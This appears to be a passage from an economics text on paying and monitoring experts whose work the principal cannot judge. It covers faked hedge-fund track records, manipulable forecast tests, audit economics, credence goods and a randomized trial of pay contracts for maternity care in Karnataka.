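The best share is 1/(1 + σ_μ²), where σ_μ² is the variance of the multiplier. Here that variance is 0.25, so the best share is 0.8 and the average surplus is 0.40. Although nobody in this example dislikes risk, some surplus is lost because the manager works hardest when work scores best, which is unrelated to when it is worth most.

A multiplier that varies more where the principal knows less can produce the same reversal as the doctored accounts in Armenia. A surgeon whose pay depends on mortality rates, for example, may avoid risky patients. Colleagues are likely to notice this for a routine operation such as removing an appendix, because they know what to expect, but experimental surgery has fewer guidelines to check against. Mortality rates are then easiest to manipulate where a hospital most needs the surgeon's judgement.

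Suppose the variance of the multiplier is 25σ², where σ is again the principal's uncertainty about which of two projects is better. Paying for output then adds σ/√π through a better choice of project, but the distortion wastes part of the 0.5 that effort could have contributed.

| Uncertainty σ | Gain from better choice | Loss from distorted effort | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
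| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.43 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.50 | +0.63 |

Suppose that watching effort costs 0.1 more than measuring output, after allowing for the agent's private benefit. The principal should pay for output when σ is zero, watch effort when σ is 0.2 or 0.5, and pay for output again when σ is 1 or more. The reversal holds only over a middle range because the distortion wastes at most 0.5, while the value of choosing the right project keeps growing as σ rises.

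That return to outcome pay depends on the model's assumption that the agent can exploit only the part of the measure that reflects effort. A manager who could also make a bad project look profitable would have less reason to choose a good one, and the gains in the second column would shrink too. Prendergast expects outcome pay to increase with uncertainty in businesses with good measures of output, such as franchising and sharecropping, but not in exploratory surgery.

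### How to manufacture a track record

The agents in these models can all do useful work. Foster and Young (2007) ask in *The Hedge Fund Game* whether performance pay can keep out agents who can't do any. They study hedge funds, largely unregulated investment pools whose managers often keep their trading strategies secret. A typical manager charges "two and twenty", meaning 2 percent of the fund each year plus 20 percent of any return above a benchmark.

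Their example is Oz, a man with no investment skill who raises $100 million. He promises to beat one-year government bonds, which yield 4 percent, by at least 10 percentage points. He then sells options that each pay the buyer $1 million if the stock market rises above a certain level by the end of the year. He sets the level so high that the market-implied chance of reaching it is 10 percent, which makes each option worth $100,000. Selling 111 of them brings in about $11.1 million. Oz puts the whole $111.1 million into Treasury bills, which is enough to pay every buyer in full if he has to.

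Nine times out of ten, the options expire worthless and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5 percent. The rest of the time, Oz pays out $111 million and leaves his investors with about $4.5 million.

In a good first year, Oz earns 2 percent of the fund plus a fifth of the 11.5 points above the benchmark, or about $4.3 million. After fees, the fund grows by 11.2 percent, and so does the next year's fee if the fund survives. This growth almost exactly offsets the 10 percent risk of collapse, so his expected fee stays at about $3.9 million a year and totals more than $19 million over five years. The chance of five years without a collapse is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and in that case the risk he took may never be discovered. Before fees, the fund earns on average about what Treasury bills would have earned.

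Foster and Young chose this scheme because it is easy to follow, and they doubt that real managers do anything so transparent. The economist Andrew Lo describes a subtler version, in which a manager sells insurance against a sharp fall in the stock market and earns steady income until the fall comes. Foster and Young think some of these strategies would be hard to detect even with a detailed audit. Many stock-focused hedge funds have returns that resemble those from Lo's strategy, although this doesn't prove that their managers intend to deceive anyone.

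The general proof works in the same way. Suppose a skilled manager can turn a fund into x times what the benchmark would have made of it in a year. An unskilled manager can sell fairly priced bets that leave the fund at exactly x times the benchmark with probability 1/x, and at zero otherwise. The average result is just the benchmark. Over T years the chance of matching the skilled manager's whole record is

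1/(x₁·x₂·…·x_T)

and if the skilled manager beats the benchmark by a constant rate α, this becomes 1/(1 + α)ᵀ. The impostor doesn't need to know how the skilled manager does it.

| Excess return to imitate | Undetected for 5 years | Undetected for 10 years | Undetected for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |
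| 20% a year | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Modest skill is therefore the easiest to fake. Reporting returns daily instead of yearly would not help, because each day's target would be smaller and easier to hit, and the odds over ten years would be the same. An impostor imitating a 3 percent excess return for ten years can expect at least 74 percent of the skilled manager's fees. The fund's expected value is also 74 percent of what the skilled manager would deliver, so investors pay the impostor at least as much per dollar of return as they would pay the skilled manager.

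The trick is unusually easy in options markets, but it can work in any job where failures are rare and severe. For example, a builder who leaves out earthquake reinforcement delivers cheaper houses every year until there is an earthquake.

### Why better fee contracts do not screen out impostors

Foster and Young distinguish two problems with fees. One is aligning the manager's interests with the investors', and the other is telling skilled managers from unskilled ones. Several common reforms help with alignment but do little to show which managers are skilled.

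A manager can still profit from faking excess returns even if investors postpone all payment until the end. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund receives a fifth of the total excess return after ten years, during which the benchmark doubles. A manager faking a 3 percent annual excess return has a 74 percent chance of collecting $13.8 million.

Requiring managers to put their own money into the fund also does little. A manager can offset the stake's gains and losses with positions elsewhere. Even if investors could prevent this, the stake would keep its expected value because the impostor's bets are fairly priced, and the impostor would still collect the fees.

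Penalizing managers when their funds collapse cannot keep out impostors who are indifferent to risk without also keeping out skilled managers. Suppose investors require the manager to lock up $10 million and forfeit it if the fund fails. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 3 percent a year could have used that money to earn an extra $3.44 million over ten years, and so will accept only a larger fee. The impostor has a 74.4 percent chance of earning the fee and a 25.6 percent chance of losing the $10 million, and breaks even at a fee of 0.256 × 10/0.744, which is also $3.44 million. Any fee that attracts the skilled manager therefore attracts the impostor too. The two thresholds are equal for every size of penalty and every target.

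This last result depends on skilled fund managers giving up a high return when they post a bond, because they could have invested that money themselves. A skilled surgeon gives up much less, because surgical skill doesn't make money grow faster. Penalties might therefore be better at separating good surgeons from bad ones, as long as the surgeons have enough to lose.

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the version of the paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. Oz's returns look excellent while they last, but anyone who saw which options he had sold would understand the scheme at once. In an earlier revision,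 Foster and Young (2008) warned that unskilled managers might drive skilled ones out of the market unless the skilled managers found a way to prove themselves other than a track record.

*Delegated portfolio management* describes continuous monitoring of trades as difficult and rather expensive. Most managers also object to it, especially those who hold assets that are hard to sell or who bet on falling prices, because disclosure could hurt their performance. The investor must also be able to interpret what it sees. Foster and Young say it is extremely hard to design measures of risk that a manager cannot get around with derivatives.

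Restrictions are a cheaper alternative, for much the same reason as in the multitask model. The best contract in *Portfolio Performance and Agency* sets both a fee and a menu of permitted investment strategies, because a manager who can trade freely can undo the fee's incentives. He and Xiong (2008), in *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility*, argue that flexibility weakens the link between a fund's performance and its manager's effort in the assigned market. The problem is worse if the manager can buy assets with frequent small gains and occasional large losses, like Oz's options. In their model, most managers therefore get a narrow mandate, while exceptionally talented ones get wide discretion. A narrow mandate also prevents ordinary managers from using any good ideas they have outside it.

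Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about pay. In their model, a manager and the investors both learn from returns how skilled the manager is, and the manager can secretly gamble to look better. Gambling is most tempting for impatient managers and for those whose early success has faded. But its effect on investors' beliefs disappears in the long run, as returns reveal the manager's true skill. A contract that keeps adjusting the payment date based on the manager's cumulative performance can therefore eliminate the temptation.

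The two conclusions are partly compatible. Makarov and Plantin want to stop a manager who may have real skill from gambling, which is closer to the alignment problem than to keeping out people who never had any skill. Their solution also relies on time, and it could take a long time. In the table of odds, an impostor imitating a 3 percent excess return is still more likely than not to have a spotless record after 20 years.

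### Forecasters who know nothing

Even when an expert produces only predictions, and the principal can compare each one with what happened, the results may not show whether the expert knows anything. A standard check is calibration, which requires, for example, that it rain on about 30 percent of the days for which a forecaster announced a 30 percent chance of rain. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass over a long period. But someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass, by choosing forecasts at random with odds based on the past record.

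Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends far beyond calibration. If a test gives its verdict by a fixed date and is very unlikely to fail an expert who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, then a forecaster with no knowledge can also pass it with about the same high probability, no matter how events turn out.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Suppose nature first picks the probabilities that will govern events, and the forecaster learns them before predicting. The forecaster can report those probabilities and pass with, for example, 95 percent probability, because the tester designed the test to pass truthful forecasters that often. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that in a game like this the forecaster can do just as well by moving first, if it may choose its predictions at random. So some random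 method of choosing predictions passes about 95 percent of the time, whatever events occur. An ignorant forecaster can work out this method from the rules of the test alone.

Suppose a one-day test fails any forecaster who gave the day's actual weather less than a 10 percent chance. An honest expert who knows the true chance of rain passes at least 90 percent of the time, but a forecaster who always says 50 percent never fails. The tester could insist on bolder predictions, but that would also fail honest experts on days when the true chance is 50 percent.

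In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) prove that if experts may propose any theory, no test that is unlikely to reject the truth can be guaranteed to expose an uninformed expert who games it within a given number of periods. Yet in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), they construct a test that is unlikely to reject the truth and that such an expert cannot reliably pass. Together, the results imply that this test cannot be guaranteed to expose an uninformed expert by any fixed date, which makes it less useful to a principal who has to decide whom to pay.

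Asking for more than a running forecast can also help. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) finds that an ignorant expert can pass many of the tests that are unlikely to reject correct forecasts. The exceptions rely on what the expert would predict after events that had not yet happened when the tester rejected the forecasts. A tester who hears only tomorrow's chance of rain each evening cannot run such a test. The expert has to provide a whole theory, including its predictions for futures that may never happen, which gives the tester some insight into the method behind the forecasts.

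Other solutions require the principal to know something about the subject. Colin Stewart considers a tester who already has beliefs about which probabilities are likely to be true. Such a tester can generally test experts effectively by accepting a small chance, as judged by those beliefs, that a genuine expert will fail. An expert whose knowledge contradicts everything the tester believes may still fail.

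*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) instead restricts the expert to theories that can be learned from data and that eventually give precise predictions, as the standard processes in statistics do. The expert names a date by which it will have learned enough to make a precise prediction about future frequencies, and the tester then checks that prediction. An expert who knows how the data arise passes the test, and an impostor cannot manipulate it. The tester need not be able to judge the theory itself, but must have good reason to believe that the subject follows regular patterns of this kind.

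## What inspection costs when the principal cannot judge the method

Seeing Oz's trades would have exposed him, but many principals can't tell good work from bad even when they see it. Inspection can still help them, because an agent who thinks an inspector might find a fault has a reason to avoid faults. How much it helps depends on the detection rate, the chance that an inspection finds a fault that exists.

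### How often to audit

The economic theory of audits grew partly out of the study of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. A higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment both deter them, but raising the chance of conviction requires spending on police, judges and juries, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine deters as many of them for less money. The cheapest policy is then to convict very rarely and fine very heavily.

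The same policy works on people who dislike risk, but not on people who like it. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the size of the punishment. In this model that pattern implies that offenders like risk, so pushing the chance of conviction towards zero is no longer the best policy.

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) applied similar reasoning to contracts. In its model, only the borrower knows what its project has earned unless someone pays for an audit, which always reveals the truth. If audits cannot be random, the best contract resembles a bond. The borrower owes a fixed sum and is audited only if it declares that it can't pay.

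Townsend also showed that random audits can do better. Suppose a borrower owes $60,000 and its project has earned either $100,000 or $20,000. A borrower who reports the low figure hands over $20,000, but loses everything if an audit shows the report was false. After a good year, an honest borrower keeps $40,000, while a liar keeps $80,000 if not audited. Auditing half of all low reports leaves a liar with $40,000 on average, the same as an honest borrower, which removes the incentive to lie. Auditing every low report would cost twice as much without any further benefit.

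A model in which the auditor always finds the truth is a poor fit for a principal who cannot judge the method. In a hypothetical example, a publisher commissions translations from a language that nobody on its staff reads. A translator can save $1,000 worth of time by guessing at the hard passages, which costs the publisher an average of $3,000 in sales. After a book comes out, the publisher can pay $10,000 for an outside reader to compare it with the original. If the reader finds the guesswork, the translator loses future commissions worth $10,000.

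Let g be what the translator gains by guessing, F the penalty, p the probability of an audit and d the detection rate. Guessing doesn't pay if the expected penalty p·d·F is at least g, which means

p ≥ g/(dF)

With these figures p must be at least 0.1/d, so the publisher's average spending on audits is $1,000/d per book.

| Detection rate d | Books audited | Audit spending per book | Publisher's net gain from auditing |
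|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | 11% | $1,111 | $1,889 |
| 0.5 | 20% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.4 | 25% | $2,500 | $500 |
| 0.3 | none | $0 | $0 |

As the reader's grasp of the language gets worse, the publisher spends more, because less accurate audits have to be more frequent. Spending reaches $3,000 when d is one third. Below that, deterring guesswork costs more than tolerating it, so spending drops from $3,000 to zero. A principal who spends little on checking may therefore understand the work very well or hardly at all.

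The sudden stop can also occur when translators differ. Suppose their gains from guessing are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. Each additional audit then deters as many translators as the one before, so the publisher should audit enough to deter all of them or not audit at all. It spends $2,000 per book with a perfect reader, $3,000 when d is two thirds, and nothing when d is lower. Spending would fall more gradually if most translators had similar gains and a few had much larger ones.

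An unskilled inspector also condemns good work. If the reader wrongly finds fault with careful translations in a share a of audits, careful translators face the penalty too, and only the difference between the two rates deters anyone:

p ≥ g/((d − a)F)

A reader who catches half of the guesswork but also condemns a fifth of the careful work would have to read a third of the books. That costs an average of $3,333 across all books, so the publisher should give up. With no false alarms, the same detection rate would cost $2,000 per book, which the publisher would pay. A reader who condemns books by coin toss also catches half of the guesswork, but deters nobody because careful work is condemned just as often.

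Rewards can replace some audits. Suppose there are no false alarms, and the publisher pays a bonus R whenever an audit finds nothing wrong. A translator who guesses then risks losing the bonus as well as paying the penalty, so the condition becomes p ≥ g/(d(F + R)). With d at 0.5 and a bonus of $10,000, the publisher needs to audit only 10 percent of its books instead of 20 percent. Careful translators expect $1,000 in bonuses per book. If they will accept an ordinary fee $1,000 lower, the publisher's checking costs fall by half.

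All of this assumes that the publisher keeps its promise to audit. Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that once a contract has made the agent behave, a costly audit is no longer in the principal's interest. The publisher gains nothing from any single audit because the book is already on sale, and translators who realise this may start guessing again. They would also find it hard to prove a broken promise, because months without an audit could be chance and an auditor's effort is hard to observe.

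### Penalties the agent cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people who can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The F in the audit condition is therefore the most the agent can actually lose, even if the contract sets a larger penalty.

If the translator has only $5,000 in future commissions to lose, the publisher must audit twice as often. It spends $2,222 per book when d is 0.9, and it stops auditing when d falls below two thirds instead of one third. If the translator can lose only $3,000, deterrence costs at least $3,333 per book, so auditing isn't worthwhile even with a perfect reader. Limited liability and ignorance compound each other because the condition depends on the product of d and F.

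Shavell compared two legal rules that closely match paying for outcomes and checking the process. Under strict liability, people who cause an accident pay for the harm however careful they were. Under the negligence rule, they pay only if a court finds that they took too little care. People with few enough assets take too little care under both rules, but the negligence rule keeps people careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. This is because proper care frees them from all liability under the negligence rule, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

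For example, suppose a firm can spend $4,000 worth of effort on precautions that cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 5 percent. The precautions are worthwhile because they save $5,000 on average. Under strict liability, an accident costs the firm everything it owns up to $100,000, and precautions reduce the chance of that by 5 percentage points, so the firm takes them only if it owns at least $80,000. Under the negligence rule, a firm that takes the precautions owes nothing if an accident happens. Taking them therefore removes the full 10 percent chance of losing its assets, so the firm needs to own only $40,000 for them to be worth taking.

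This advantage depends on the court's ability to recognise carelessness. If the court recognises it in only half of cases and never blames a careful firm, the firm again needs $80,000 before it takes precautions. If the court recognises carelessness less often than that, judging the process does worse than simply making the firm pay for accidents.

One remedy is compulsory insurance. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could cause $1 billion of harm. An insurer that can see how careful the utility is will charge more for carelessness, and the utility will then take the right amount of care. But if the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the policy removes the utility's reason to train them, and the plant may be less safe than without insurance. The government could instead regulate safety directly, but it would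 need to know which rules to write.

To set a fine that an offender can afford, an authority must find out how much the offender owns, which may require a separate audit. Polinsky, in *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe*, shows that the best fine for lying about one's wealth equals the fine for the offence divided by the probability of an audit. If the offence carries a $10,000 fine and the authority audits a quarter of those who claim they cannot pay, a rich offender caught lying should pay $40,000.

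### Experts who both diagnose and treat

Sometimes the buyer doesn't know what work is needed. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define credence goods as goods and services for which the expert knows more than the customer about the quality the customer needs. A driver may know that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine. Other economists use the term for qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase, such as whether a fishing boat caught its tuna without harming dolphins.

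An expert can cheat such a buyer by doing too much, doing too little, or charging for work it didn't do. Two conditions limit this. Under liability, the buyer can hold the expert responsible for the outcome if the problem remains, which rules out doing too little. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment the expert carried out, which rules out charging for a different one. Verifiability concerns the process, but it requires the buyer only to identify the treatment, not to judge whether it was the right one.

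Suppose half of all broken cars need a minor repair, which costs a mechanic $100, and the rest need a major one, which costs $500. The major repair fixes either fault. The mechanic can tell the faults apart at no cost, and does the right thing when there is nothing to gain from doing otherwise.

| What protects the customer | Price of minor / major repair | What the mechanic does |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | $150 / $700 | Major repair on every car |
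| Verifiability | $250 / $550 | Minor repair on every car |
| Verifiability | $150 / $550 | Right repair, right price |
| Liability | $150 / $550 | Right repair, but always charges $550 |
| Liability | $350 for either | Right repair |
| Neither | $150 / $550 | Minor repair on every car, but always charges $550 |

Verifiability keeps the mechanic honest when both repairs earn the same profit, here $50. A mechanic who posts prices in advance may choose such prices without outside pressure. If a working car is worth $1,000 to its owner, doing the right repair on each car produces an average gain of $700 for the mechanic and customer to share, compared with $500 from major repairs on every car and $400 from minor repairs on every car. So customers who can work out which repairs a price list will lead to will pay most when the list favours neither repair. They need to know what each repair costs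 the mechanic, but not what is wrong with their car.

Liability makes the mechanic choose the cheapest repair that works, which is also the right one. It doesn't stop overcharging, so the customer should agree on a flat price before the diagnosis. The mechanic then loses $150 on each major repair and must not be allowed to turn those cars away. Dulleck et al. later tested both conditions in the laboratory in *The Economics of Credence Goods*.

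Equal profits remove the mechanic's reason to cheat, but they don't give him a reason to diagnose the fault carefully. If a proper diagnosis takes effort that the customer can't see, the mechanic can skip it and guess, like the adviser on a flat fee who skipped the research. Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, study this problem when payment can depend only on the customer's own report of the result. If the cheap treatment fails, the customer has to wait for the expensive one. They find that a contract can always achieve the best possible result if nobody minds the delay, but this is harder the more impatient the parties are. Hiring one expert to diagnose and another to treat removes the difficulty.

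### When the two sides disagree about quality

A client's report is often an opinion that no court can check. A client may sincerely think a consultant's work is poor while the consultant just as sincerely thinks it is excellent. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, ask what contract works best when each side has only a private impression of the agent's performance.

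If pay depends on what the client reports, the client can save money by claiming to be disappointed. The consultant must be able to retaliate when the client makes that claim, for example by damaging the client's reputation or doing worse work later. These reprisals benefit nobody, and some will happen even when neither side lies, because honest people sometimes disagree. MacLeod and Tan point to evidence from New Jersey, where crime rose after arbitrators ruled against a police union in a pay dispute.

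In this example, inspection costs more when the client judges less well. Suppose a consultant earns a $1,000 bonus if the client reports excellent work. Both think the work excellent 60 percent of the time and poor 20 percent of the time. Only the client is pleased in another 10 percent of cases, and only the consultant in the last 10 percent. When the client is pleased, the consultant agrees six times out of seven, so a reprisal must cost the client at least 7/6 of the bonus, or $1,167, to deter an unfair report. Honest disagreement triggers the reprisal 10 percent of the time, at an average cost of $117 per contract. If the client judges less well, so that both are pleased only 40 percent of the time and each kind of disagreement occurs 20 percent of the time, the reprisal must cost $1,500 and the average cost rises to $300.

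MacLeod and Tan call this arrangement an authority contract. The principal judges the work before the agent responds, and the agent's pay depends only on that judgment. In a sales contract, the agent first reports how good the work was and charges accordingly, and the principal then retaliates if it feels overcharged. Experts who sell advice often work this way, and letting the better-informed side speak first seems sensible.

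But a sales contract lets the expert plan the work and the report together. MacLeod and Tan call this guile, a term from the economist Oliver Williamson. An expert might decide at the start to call the work excellent however it turns out, and choose how hard to work accordingly. In one of their examples, such an expert works harder than agreed, and they compare this to doctors performing unnecessary procedures.

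The contract has to make every such plan unprofitable. If both sides grade the work on a five-point scale, the expert could follow any of 5⁵, or 3,125, rules for turning what it sees into what it reports. With a ten-point scale, there are 10 billion. An authority contract has to satisfy only 22 conditions in the first case and 92 in the second, plus one for each kind of useless work that might impress the principal. These counts measure how hard a contract is to design, not how much it costs to run. Guile also adds no cost when the principal's impression is just the expert's with added noise that the expert can't influence. Even then, an authority contract, in which the less informed side judges first, can be more efficient if the scale has more than two grades.

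### How watching can make experts conform

Inspection can do harm even when it costs nothing. The economist Andrea Prat argued in 2005, in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, that when the principal can see an expert's actions, an expert who wants to appear able may ignore what it knows and do what the principal expects an able expert to do. Letting the principal see the consequences of those actions gives the expert a reason to choose the right ones.

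Suppose a standard treatment is right for 60 percent of patients and an unusual one is right for the other 40 percent. Half of all doctors read the test results perfectly, the other half do no better than a coin toss, and no doctor knows which group they are in. If all doctors followed their own readings, they would choose the right treatment 75 percent of the time.

A hospital that sees only the choice of treatment will reason that skilled doctors choose the standard one 60 percent of the time and unskilled doctors 50 percent. It will raise its estimate of the chance that a doctor is skilled from 50 to 55 percent after a standard treatment and lower it to 44 percent after an unusual one. Doctors who care about their reputation will therefore all choose the standard treatment, whatever the tests show. They are then right only 60 percent of the time, and the hospital learns nothing about who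 is skilled.

Now suppose the hospital sees only whether the treatment was right. A success raises its estimate that the doctor is skilled to 67 percent, and a failure proves that the doctor is unskilled. If a doctor's reading favours the unusual treatment, that treatment has a two-thirds chance of being right and the usual one has a one-third chance, so the doctor follows the reading. In this example, it does no harm if the hospital also sees which treatment the doctor chose, because the result shows which one was right. But if the hospital has to decide on reappointments before the results arrive, it can judge doctors only by their choice of treatment, and they conform.

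A principal who understands the test results can check whether an unusual treatment fits them. Without that expertise, the principal can only compare the doctor's choice with what doctors usually do, which increases the risk that the doctor will follow usual practice even when the results support a different treatment.

### Hiring a second expert

A principal can improve the detection rate, d, by paying someone else who understands the work. In the translation example, auditing is worthwhile as long as the cost of an audit divided by the detection rate is no more than $30,000. A specialist who charges $20,000 and catches 90 percent of the guesswork meets this test at $22,222. An amateur who charges $10,000 and catches 30 percent fails it at $33,333. Sending the same book to two such amateurs is worse, because even if their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch only 51 percent for $20,000,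 which comes to $39,216.

The specialist must also do the work. A publisher that can't judge a translation can't easily judge a report on one, and a lazy specialist could simply approve every book. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, by Ichihashi and colleagues, studies how a lead scientist or engineer can get team members to check each other. Each agent investigates one question, and the answers to closely related questions usually agree. The principal knows the answer to one question in its own field, and can reward agents whose reports match the answers to neighbouring questions.

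Having two agents check each other may fail, because if one expects the other to make up an answer, matching it is a matter of luck and there is no point in working. Ichihashi and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest contract under which all agents work whatever they expect of one another. In that contract, the principal uses its own knowledge to give the agent whose question is closest to that knowledge a reason to work. That agent's report is then reliable enough to be used in the same way for the next agent, and so on.

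Suppose three agents work on a chain of questions. Each question has the same answer as the next 90 percent of the time, and the two possible answers are equally likely. Investigating costs an agent $1,000 and raises the chance of a match from 50 percent, for a made-up answer, to 90 percent. The bonus for a match must therefore be $2,500 to cover the cost of investigating. Each agent then expects to earn $2,250, so the chain of three costs $6,750. If the principal instead compared all three reports directly with its own answer, matches would be less reliable for agents further along the chain, and the same work would cost about $7,770.

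The chain costs more than mutual checking would if every agent could be sure that the others were working. It also gives the principal a reason to keep the agents' questions closer to its own field than would be best for discovery, since it pays less for each link when the questions are close together. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest that the principal can avoid this by keeping assignments confidential and occasionally giving two agents almost the same question, with a large bonus if their answers agree. An agent whose question is far from the principal's field then can't rule out that another well-informed agent is working on nearly the same one.

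### Questions that only an honest expert can answer

Computer scientists have studied how someone with little computing power can check the answers of someone with a great deal. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the expert random questions that are easy to answer if the expert's claim is true and hard to answer if it is false.

Suppose a dealer tells a colour-blind collector that two otherwise identical stamps have different colours. The collector hides the stamps, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the dealer can always answer correctly, but if they are the same, the dealer can only guess and has a one in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Ten rounds therefore expose a false claim more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though the collector cannot see the difference between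 the colours.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a checker with limited time can use such methods to verify the solution to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding the solution would take far too long. But the claim must be precise enough to turn into a mathematical statement, which rules out claims that a translation reads well or that a patient needed an operation. The checker must also be able to carry out the small tests, and the expert must not be able to predict them. The expert may have to do extra work to answer them.

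In 2012, Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced rational proofs, which use payment to reduce the work of checking even further. A rational proof only has to make the truth the most profitable answer for an expert who wants to earn as much as possible, while an interactive proof has to catch an expert who will try anything to pass off a false claim.

For example, a client has an electronic lock with 20 switches and wants to know how many of the 1,048,576 possible settings open it. Testing one setting is easy, but testing them all would take the client too long. The expert states the share q of settings that work. The client tries one setting at random, records x = 1 if it opens the lock and x = 0 if it doesn't, and pays

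$1,000 × (1 − (x − q)²)

If the true share is m, the expert's average pay is

$1,000 × (1 − m(1 − m) − (q − m)²)

which is highest when q = m. The client has induced a truthful answer about a million settings by trying one of them.

The weakness is that small errors cost the expert very little. Misstating the share by 10 percentage points reduces the average payment by $10, and misstating it by one point reduces it by 10 cents. If finding the true share takes $50 worth of work, and an expert who guesses is typically off by 10 points, the client must raise the $1,000 to at least $5,000 to make the work worthwhile. An expert whose count is wrong by a single setting loses about a billionth of a dollar, so it has almost no reason to be exact. The method also assumes that the expert has no other stake in the answer, but a lock maker who wanted to hide a 10-point flaw would willingly give up the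 $10.

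## Experiments that assigned experts to different contracts

Comparing experts who already work under different contracts is a weak test of these models, because the experts helped choose those contracts. Doctors who are paid bonuses may get better results because of the bonus, or because good doctors look for jobs that offer one. Assigning contracts at random rules out the second explanation. Few researchers have done this to compare paying for process with paying for results, partly because they have to measure both.

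### Maternity care in Karnataka

Mohanan, Donato and colleagues ran such an experiment between 2012 and 2014 with private doctors who delivered babies in rural Karnataka, in southern India (*Different Strokes for Different Folks*, 2019). They randomly offered some providers pay for following medical guidelines, some pay for good health results, and the rest neither. All three groups received the same guidelines from the World Health Organization and the Indian government. The final sample had 38 providers paid for following guidelines, 53 paid for results and 44 in the control group.

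The results contract covered four outcomes: heavy bleeding after birth (post-partum haemorrhage), sepsis, pre-eclampsia (a disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy) and the death of the newborn. For example, a provider earned 850 rupees (then about $17) for each percentage point its patients' haemorrhage rate was below 35 percent, and 15,000 rupees if none of its newborn patients died. The guidelines contract covered five areas of care, from pregnancy to advice on looking after the baby. If a provider's patients received more than 65 percent of the recommended childbirth care, the provider earned 750 rupees for each percentage point above that level. Either contract could pay up to about 150,000 rupees, slightly more than 15 percent of a specialist's salary.

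In the control group, 36.5 percent of mothers had a haemorrhage. Paying for following guidelines lowered the rate by 8.4 percentage points, and paying for results lowered it by 7.4. The difference between these two effects is well within the margin of error. Averaged over the two contracts, the rate fell by about 21 percent. Haemorrhage is the leading cause of maternal death in India, so this is a large benefit for a modest bonus.

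Neither contract detectably changed the other three outcomes, which providers had less room to improve. Doctors can do little to prevent pre-eclampsia, and 99 percent of the control group already wore gloves, a key precaution against sepsis. Most newborn deaths have causes other than complications during birth.

The two paid groups also worked in similar ways. Both were about 7 percentage points more likely than the control group to stock injectable drugs that reduce bleeding, although 93 percent of control clinics already had them. Mohanan and colleagues found little evidence that, on average, providers paid for results used their freedom to invent new methods.

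### Did specialists do better when paid for results?

If outcome pay works by drawing on agents' specific knowledge, it should work best for agents who have such knowledge. Mohanan and colleagues model this by assuming that less-skilled providers are mistaken about how well different treatments work. These providers act on their mistaken beliefs when paid for results, but they follow the guidelines when paid to do so, and their mistakes then do no harm. Skill should therefore matter only under the results contract.

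About 59 percent of the providers had advanced training in obstetrics or a related field. Among those paid for results, haemorrhage rates were 9 percentage points lower for providers with this training than for those without it. Among those paid for following guidelines, the rates did not differ significantly by training. Combining the trial's estimates gives the effect of each contract at each level of training, compared with similarly trained providers in the control group.

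| Change in haemorrhage rate, percentage points | Paid for guidelines | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| Advanced training | −10.6 | −10.1 |

Specialists improved by about the same amount under both contracts. The 9-point gap is between specialists and less-trained providers when both were paid for results, and it arises because paying for results led to almost no improvement in the less-trained group. The trial therefore gives principals no reason to prefer paying specialists for results, and some reason to avoid paying less-trained providers that way.

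Even the 9-point gap is uncertain, because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. Specialists also tend to work in better-equipped clinics, and once the analysis accounts for equipment and staffing, the gap stays the same size but could easily be due to chance. In the published version of the study, *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) write only that specialists "may have performed better" under output contracts.

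Specialists paid for results were also 36 percentage points more likely than the control group to report introducing a new way of delivering care. For specialists paid to follow guidelines, the difference was 14 points, which could be due to chance. The specialists reported these changes themselves, at the first visit after they signed the contracts, and their reports don't establish that the new strategies reduced bleeding.

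### Why the cheaper contract was not necessarily better

The average provider earned INR 13,850 (about $252) under the guidelines contract and INR 56,812 (about $1,033) under the results contract. Haemorrhage fell by the same amount under both, so paying for process cost about a quarter as much in this trial. But Mohanan and colleagues warn against concluding that paying for process is more efficient in general.

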